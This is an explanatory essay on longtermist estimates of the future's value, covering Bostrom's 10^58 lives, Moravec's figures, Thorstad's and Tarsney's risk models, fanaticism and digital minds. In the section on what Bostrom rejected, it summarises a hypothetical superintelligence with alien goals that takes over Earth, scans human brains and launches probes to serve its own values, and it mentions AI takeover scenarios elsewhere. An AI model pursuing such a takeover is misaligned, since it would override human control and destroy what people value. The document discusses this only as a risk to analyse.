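| Operations over the whole period | 10^85 |
| Operations for one life, at 10^18 a second for 100 years | 10^27 |
| Human lives | 10^58 |

Each amount is rounded to a power of ten after the first line. Without rounding, the answer is about 6 × 10^57.

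Bostrom's later estimate is based on about twenty million times as many stars as the one in "Astronomical Waste", ten times as many operations per brain, and 100,000 times as much computing power per star. For that computing power, he replaces Bradbury's 10^42 operations a second with roughly the number of bits that the Sun's output could erase each second at room temperature. He calls the total a lower bound because reversible or colder computers could do more.

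The estimate may be too high because it counts one operation for each bit that a star's energy could erase, although a single operation of the kind used in brain estimates may erase many bits. If each operation erased a thousand bits, the total would fall to 10^55 lives. Reversible computing might make up the difference, but then the estimate would depend on a technology that Bostrom presents as a possible bonus.

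Later texts soon quoted the final number without the steps behind it. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for an online reading group, gives the size of the endowment as 10^85 operations and 10^58 lives. Pablo (2022) repeats 10^35 and 10^58 from a later publication by Bostrom and two co-authors, adding that the figures count humans only for convenience. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* keeps the older figure of 10^42 operations a second for each star but raises the number of stars to 4 × 10^20. At its estimate of 10^16 operations a second per person, this would support 4 × 10^46 people at once.

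### The coincidence with Moravec's number

Moravec's corrected estimate in "Pigs in Cyberspace", 10^52 cities of a million inhabitants each, also comes to 10^58 people, but the two figures measure different things.

| | Moravec, 1992 | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure counts | People stored at the same time | Lives lived over the whole future |
| Region | The visible universe | The part probes could reach |
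| Number of stars | 10^22 | 2 × 10^20 |
| What sets the limit | Atoms available for memory | Energy available for computing |
| People at one time | 10^58 | About 10^49 |
| Period covered | A single moment | About 30 billion years |

Bostrom's endowment could run about 10^49 people at once, a billion times fewer than Moravec wanted to store. Over roughly 300 million successive generations, that adds up to 10^58 lives. Moravec's people would live about 3 × 10^66 lives if they could all run continuously for the same period, but starlight could not power them all.

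Moravec counted more stars and far more people around each star, while Bostrom counted far more time. These differences happen to cancel, so the agreement between the two estimates is not evidence for either one.

### How the numbers were passed on

The sources that these works cite show how they used the earlier writers.

| Work | Earlier writers it draws on | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Ćirković | Dyson, Tipler, Hanson and Sandberg | The far future of life, and Dyson's entropy per person |
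| "Astronomical Waste" | Drexler, Bradbury, Kurzweil and Moravec | The computing power of stars and brains |
| *Eternity in six hours* | Dyson, Freitas, Drexler, Bradbury and Hanson | Swarms, probes, dismantling planets and the silence of the sky |
| *Superintelligence* | Dyson and Moravec | Collecting starlight, and whether human-level AI is possible |

Bradbury is the clearest link. He advised Ćirković, supplied the figure Bostrom used for a star, and wrote the unpublished analysis that inspired the plan for Mercury. His ideas and news of Sandberg's 1999 paper in the *Journal of Transhumanism* had both appeared on the Extropians' mailing list.

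That journal later became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* and held the 2002 symposium. Its editor, Mark Walker (2002), announced to the list on 1 June, in *Practical Cosmology Symposium*, that Ćirković's paper and "Astronomical Waste" were the first two contributions. Ćirković and Bostrom had written *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis* together in 2000, and Ćirković thanked Bostrom for discussing the new paper.

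Moravec's influence is harder to trace. Neither Ćirković nor *Eternity in six hours* cites him. "Astronomical Waste" cites *Robot* for its low estimate of the brain's computing power, and *Superintelligence* cites him when discussing whether engineers can repeat what evolution achieved. Bostrom certainly knew Moravec's work, but these references do not show that he took the cosmic estimate from "Pigs in Cyberspace" or that the moral argument came from the Extropians. The documents do show that a small group exchanged drafts and numbers, and that later work reused several of those numbers.

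### What Bostrom kept and what he rejected

Bostrom kept the earlier calculations about stars and computers, the digital minds and the self-replicating probes, but he changed the forecast. Tipler and Moravec had expected the expansion to happen whatever people wanted. In *Superintelligence*, a civilisation can go extinct or survive long enough to become almost unstoppable, and people can raise or lower the probability that it reaches the stars.

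Bostrom imagines a "wise singleton", a united, patient society that has no outside rivals and is alert to existential risk. He argues that it could eventually settle the universe even if it began with today's technology and intelligence. He thinks natural disasters are rare enough that it could postpone dangerous inventions while it learned to handle them. He does not predict that humanity will do this, because it is neither united nor especially patient.

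Bostrom also cares which minds inherit the universe. In 1995 *Wired* profiled Moravec under a headline, preserved by Elon University, that said robots would displace humans but "He Isn't Worried". Bostrom was worried because, as he argues in *Superintelligence*, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine may be far cleverer than people and still pursue nothing that they value.

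Bostrom cares whether the lives of humanity's heirs are good, not whether they are biological, and most of the 10^58 lives he estimates are digital. He pictures the happiness of each life as a single teardrop and adds, in a passage that *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* reprints, "It is really important that we make sure these truly are tears of joy."

A superintelligence with other goals could use the endowment just as efficiently. Bostrom describes one that covers the Earth with solar panels and computers, scans human brains if they contain anything useful, and launches self-replicating probes. It would check every copy's software for errors, so that the probes used whatever they reached to serve its original values. Moravec had expected natural selection to keep changing the minds in space, but in Bostrom's scenario, whoever launches the first probes may decide what most of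 the reachable universe is used for.

Moravec had considered a similar takeover of Earth good for humanity. Bostrom counts such a takeover as an existential catastrophe if the machines do not share our values, even if they later fill every reachable galaxy.

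## Disputes over astronomical value (2013 to 2026)

In his Rutgers University doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Beckstead reached a conclusion similar to Bostrom's from broader moral assumptions. He argued that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the general path our descendants follow over millions, billions and trillions of years. Extinction would end that path, while passing on better institutions or values might improve it. He distinguished such changes from speeding up development, which brings much the same future sooner.

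Muehlhauser (2013), in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, introduced Beckstead as a new research fellow at Bostrom's institute and a board member of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and the argument for the far future's importance gave them a reason to spend money on it.

### What a hundred dollars might buy

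Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) compares spending money to help people in the near future with spending it to improve the far future, which begins about a century from now. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. The paper's near-future benchmark is a charity that hands out mosquito nets and saves about one life for every $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For strong longtermism to hold, some other use of $100 must do far more good than that in expectation, meaning when each possible result is weighted by its probability.

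How much value is at stake depends on how many people the future will hold. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) estimates that number for futures of different sizes, with and without conscious digital minds.

| Where people live | Biological lives | Lives if minds can be digital |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, for about a million years | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| The Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
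| The Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| All the galaxies we could affect | 10^45 | 10^54 |

Newberry's biological figure for the Milky Way is lower than his own method implies. He multiplies the Solar System's capacity, 2 × 10^19 people per century, by the number of stars in the Galaxy, about 10^11. The product is 2 × 10^30 people per century, but he reports 10^25. The corrected total is about 10^41 lives.

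Newberry also describes a sceptic who rules out settling other stars and gives humanity one chance in 10,000 of settling the Solar System. He says this person should still expect 10^28 lives, but multiplying the sceptic's figures gives about 10^23, a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived.

Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10^24, but they repeat their calculations with 10^18 and 10^14. For the last figure, they assume that nobody ever leaves Earth and that no digital mind is ever conscious.

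| Use of $100 | Lives gained if the future holds 10^24 | If it holds 10^18 | If it holds 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Only the work on AI beats mosquito nets on the smallest estimate, and its figures are the least certain of the three. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that a well-spent $1 billion would prevent 1 percent of such catastrophes. They admit there is no hard quantitative evidence for how much such spending achieves.

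### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the utilitarian arithmetic but disputes the assumption that the future will be long. People who want to spend heavily on preventing extinction often believe that the risk is high. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that this belief undermines their case, because a high risk makes a long future less likely.

Suppose each century has the same value v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

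V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth four centuries. If people eliminated this century's risk but not later risks, it would be worth five. At a risk of 2 percent, doing the same would raise the value from 49 centuries to 50. The gain is one century in both cases because, when the risk is higher, people have more to prevent now but less future to save.

Expansion through space makes reducing risk astronomically valuable only if the risk per century is also very low. If people settle space in every direction at a steady speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and the value of each century might grow in the same way. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 60 present-day centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 75 billion if the risk is 0.02 percent.

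The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will soon end. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01 percent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries, even without growth. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only three centuries. If it lasts fifty, the cut is worth a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before the period ends.

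Thorstad therefore asks why the danger should pass so soon. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should put more of their effort into safety. Thorstad answers that new technology causes most of the risk, and that technology meant for safety can add to it. For example, equipment that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

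Ćirković and others expect settling space to make humanity safer. It would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts the natural existential risk for the next century at one in 10,000 and the total existential risk at one in six. A hostile superintelligence that had conquered Earth could probably reach Mars too. Distances of many light years might protect people, but they will not spread that far for many millennia.

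Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will itself end existential risk. Bostrom suggested this when he described a single authority that could manage every such risk. The omission is large because many people who fear AI also think a safe superintelligence could prevent most other disasters.

Someone who thinks Thorstad is probably right may still place a very large value on reducing the risk. If there is one chance in a million that the risk drops to one in ten billion per century after two dangerous centuries, that possibility alone makes a 10 percent cut in this century's risk worth 160 centuries. Thorstad has conceded that such small chances can restore astronomical value in his models. He replies that several objections together may lower the estimate enough to avoid this result, even if no single one does.

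### Whether anyone can steer that far ahead

A long future gives us a reason to act only if we can predict how our actions will affect it. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) points out that experts forecast politics and economics poorly even a few years ahead. Greaves and MacAskill observe that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future might have spread Christianity by force, without thinking of science.

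Greaves and MacAskill reply that one can expect some effects, such as the extinction of a species, to last without predicting the details. They concede that nobody knows what the far future will be like, but think it is too pessimistic to suppose that work on AI safety is as likely to do harm as good.

Tarsney's model tests how long an effect has to last. It compares giving $1 million to a health charity with spending the same amount to make human survival over the next thousand years slightly more likely. The expected value of the second option is

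p × ∫ (v_E + v_S n(t)) e^(−rt) dt

where p is the increase in the chance of survival, v_E is the value of civilisation on Earth each year, v_S is its value around each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t. That number grows with the cube of time, though more slowly once settlers have filled the Galaxy.

The last factor, e^(−rt), is the probability that the original success still makes a difference at time t. The rate r covers later extinctions and events that would have produced a civilisation anyway, such as the arrival of aliens. Exponential decay eventually outweighs cubic growth, but this takes a very long time if r is low. While growth is purely cubic, the integral is proportional to 1/r⁴, so dividing r by ten makes the result 10,000 times larger.

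In a later version of the paper, Tarsney sets p at 2 × 10^−14. He gets this figure by assuming that a thousand years of work by all of humanity could raise the chance of survival by only one percentage point, then calculating how much of that labour $1 million would buy. He estimates that the health charity would provide 10,000 years of healthy life.

The following figures use these two numbers. They also assume that settlement begins in a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of light speed, that the Galaxy has 200 billion stars, and that Earth and every settled star each support ten billion people.

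| Chance per century that the effect ends | Healthy years gained if people settle the stars | Healthy years gained if they stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 | 0.09 |
| 3% | 13,000 | 0.7 |
| 0.1% | 11 billion | 20 |

If people settle space, spending $1 million on preventing human extinction does more good than giving it to a health charity as long as the risk of extinction is below about 3 percent per century. If people stay on Earth, the risk has to be below about two in a million per century.

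Tarsney reaches a mixed conclusion because we do not know the true rate. Someone who gives only one chance in a thousand to the bottom row should still expect about 11 million healthy years from settlement, a thousand times what the health charity offers. So anyone who simply maximises expected value has a strong case for longtermism. But on some plausible views of the world, nearly all of that value comes from very unlikely possibilities.

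### Long shots

Acting on such possibilities can seem fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the thousand die. A stranger could exploit the same reasoning by promising, without evidence, an enormous reward in exchange for your wallet.

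Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas used a sequence of gambles to show why rejecting fanaticism, and so refusing every such gamble, is difficult. A sequence of this kind could begin with saving a thousand lives for certain. Each step then lowers the chance of success by 1 percent of its current value and multiplies the number of lives by ten, which seems an improvement. After about 2,750 steps, the chance is one in a trillion. Anyone who accepts every step must prefer this last gamble to saving the thousand for certain, unless preferences can run in a circle. Someone who stops along the way must say that, from that point on, no reward is large enough to make up for a slightly smaller chance of success.

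Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) raises a different problem for theories that avoid fanaticism by making each additional life count for less as the total value in the world grows. Under these theories, the right choice between two charities could depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, although neither charity can affect them. Wilkinson considers such results harder to accept than fanaticism.

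These arguments show that every known alternative to expected value has strange implications, but expected value has them too, as in the example of the stranger's promise. Greaves and MacAskill call fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their case could fail.

They also argue that the probabilities are not that small. On their figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. People wear seat belts to avoid much smaller risks, such as the one-in-a-million chance of dying on a 500-mile drive. But a single donor who gives $10,000 has about a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference, so this argument is stronger for governments than for individuals.

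It also covers only the chance of averting the catastrophe. People must then settle the Galaxy to gain the lives in Newberry's larger scenarios. If settlement has one chance in 10,000, the chance that $1 billion leads to it falls to about one in a billion, even when a government spends the money.

### Which lives count, and whether they are good

People with a person-affecting view, who think it is no loss if someone never comes to exist, can ignore Newberry's totals when they think about extinction. Greaves and MacAskill accept this but reply that AI might instead lead to a permanent dictatorship or take control itself, and that either could still fill space with enormous numbers of people or digital minds. Making those lives better is good on most person-affecting views, because a huge population will exist in any case.

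Other critics doubt that a huge population would be good. In Newberry's scenario for the Solar System, if one life in a million were not worth living, there would be 10^21 such lives, ten billion times the number of people who have ever lived. A utilitarian could say the happy lives outweigh them, but someone who thinks preventing misery matters much more than creating happiness could conclude that space is better left empty.

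In *What does the future ask of us?*, Mogensen shows that the long-run future can dominate our decisions even if adding a happy person makes the world no better, while adding a miserable one makes it worse. The misery the future might contain would still matter enormously. The size of the future therefore makes our decisions matter more, but does not show whether we should try to fill it.

Recent work by longtermists has also moved in this direction. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that avoiding extinction and AI takeover is not enough, because a surviving civilisation could still achieve only a small part of what was possible. If humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and the average surviving future is a tenth as good as the best one, the expected value is 8 percent of the best. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10 percent, while making every surviving future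 as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent. However, improving the future may be much harder than ensuring survival, and people disagree more about what would count as an improvement.

*Maxipok* is Bostrom's name for the rule that we should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, the main defence of this rule is that nearly all possible futures are either almost worthless or close to a single very high value. If so, the value of the future would depend almost entirely on whether we avoid such a catastrophe.

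The essay examines three reasons for expecting such a split. Societies might all eventually converge on nearly the best form, there might be an upper limit on how good a future can be, or the best uses of resources might be far better than nearly all others. Convergence is hard to rely on if early decisions can last. A civilisation could survive and fill its galaxies with copies of one mediocre society, and might then have nobody left who wanted to change it.

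### If computers cannot be conscious

Bostrom's figure of 10^58 lives depends on substrate independence and is 10^15 times his largest estimate for biological lives, 10^43. Newberry gets a much smaller difference. He assumes that a digital mind uses about as much power as a human brain and that 1 percent of a star's light runs such minds. On those assumptions, the Solar System could support about 10,000 times as many digital people as biological ones. With his figure for the Milky Way corrected, the ratio there is also about 10,000.

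The two estimates differ mainly because Bostrom assumed computers close to the theoretical limit of efficiency. Removing every digital mind from Newberry's table still leaves 10^27 lives in the Solar System, 1,000 times the 10^24 that Greaves and MacAskill use. They point out that the leading theories of mind allow for digital consciousness, and that it would be overconfident to rule it out. A 50 percent chance that computers can be conscious only halves the expected number of digital lives. Without digital minds, settling the Galaxy would also be less likely, because biological people are much harder to send between the stars.

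Greaves and MacAskill's reply to person-affecting views also relies on digital minds. In many of their AI takeover scenarios, nearly all of the later population are AIs. If those AIs feel nothing, their lives cannot go well or badly, and the huge population whose lives we were supposed to improve does not exist. Machine succession would then be the worst case for anyone whose argument relied on large future populations, since the machines could occupy every reachable star without creating any of the value that was supposed to justify the expansion.

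### Whether expansion is possible or wise

The estimates also assume that people, or their successors, can and will settle space. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no known scientific obstacle, and ask whether learning that our descendants had spread across many solar systems would surprise us as much as winning the lottery. Most people would probably be less surprised, so a chance of one in many millions looks too low. But this doesn't show that settlers would fill the Galaxy to its limits. Thorstad notes that demographers expect the human population to shrink eventually, and that cubic growth requires a civilisation determined to expand in every direction for a very long time.

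The science writer Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, is much more dismissive in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that radiation, toxic soil and the lack of breathable air make Mars a terrible refuge, and that Earth would be a better place to live even after an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. He also thinks that dreams of superintelligence and space empires give technology billionaires a flattering excuse for their power and distract from present problems.

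Becker's objections to Mars are strong against plans to build a self-sufficient city there soon, but weaker against the largest estimates, which allow millions of years and often assume machines that need neither air nor soil. The political charge is a good reason to check the calculations carefully, especially when the people who quote them also sell rockets or AI, but it cannot show that the calculations are wrong.

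In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney objects that expansion could succeed and still be a disaster. He counts long-range nuclear missiles as space technology, since they travel through space to reach their targets, and concludes that space activity has already made humanity less safe. He thinks colonies would make matters worse, because rival worlds could go to war and use asteroids as weapons, and their populations might eventually become different species with little sympathy for one another. He recommends giving up colonisation for the foreseeable future and using space to monitor the Earth and control arms.

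If Deudney is right, expansion could lengthen the dangerous period in Thorstad's model instead of ending it. Colonies many light years apart might have little reason to fight, but humanity would first have to survive a long period when all its settlements were within easy reach of one another.

A longtermist could accept much of Deudney's advice. Bostrom's formula implies that even a small improvement in the chance of survival justifies a very long delay, so the value of the distant future gives no reason to rush. The longtermist and Deudney would then disagree over whether to give up colonisation or only postpone it.

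Existing law offers little guidance on how to divide up other stars or whose values a self-replicating probe may carry. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations to claim sovereignty over the Moon and other celestial bodies, but countries disagree about how far this limits mining. Since 2015, American law has let companies own what they extract in space. Neither the treaty nor the American law contains a rule for either question. If early settlers can keep what they claim and pass on their values, agreeing on such rules before anyone leaves would be one way to improve the future in MacAskill's sense.

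### How much of the conclusion survives

Estimates of the number of future lives are so large mainly because they assume space settlement and a low long-term extinction risk. Without settlement, Newberry estimates 10^14 biological lives. With a constant extinction risk of 20 percent per century and a population fixed at ten billion people per century, the expected total is only 4 × 10^10. Including digital minds multiplies an already enormous total by 10,000 on Newberry's assumptions and by far more on Bostrom's.

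The practical conclusion can hold even with nearly all these zeros removed. The figures below are based on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety reduces the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, with catastrophe taken to mean extinction.

| Assumption about the future | Lives gained per $100 |
|---|---|
| It holds 10^24 lives | 1 trillion |
| It holds 10^14 lives, all on Earth | 100 |
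| It has ten billion people per century and a constant 20% risk | 0.05 |
| Only the eight billion or so people alive today count | 0.008 |

Mosquito nets save 0.025 lives for the same money, so spending on AI safety would still be twice as effective as nets in the third row, but only a third as effective in the fourth. The fourth row assumes a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century. If the chance is 1 percent, the low end of the range that Greaves and MacAskill take from expert opinion, the fourth row's figure rises to 0.08 lives, and AI safety spending is more effective than nets even without counting future people.

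At this scale, small changes in the estimates can reverse the result. If $1 billion prevents only a tenth as many catastrophes as they assume, the nets are again the better use of the money in the third row and in both versions of the fourth. Whether to spend the money then depends on what it can achieve this century, which nobody can calculate from the number of stars.
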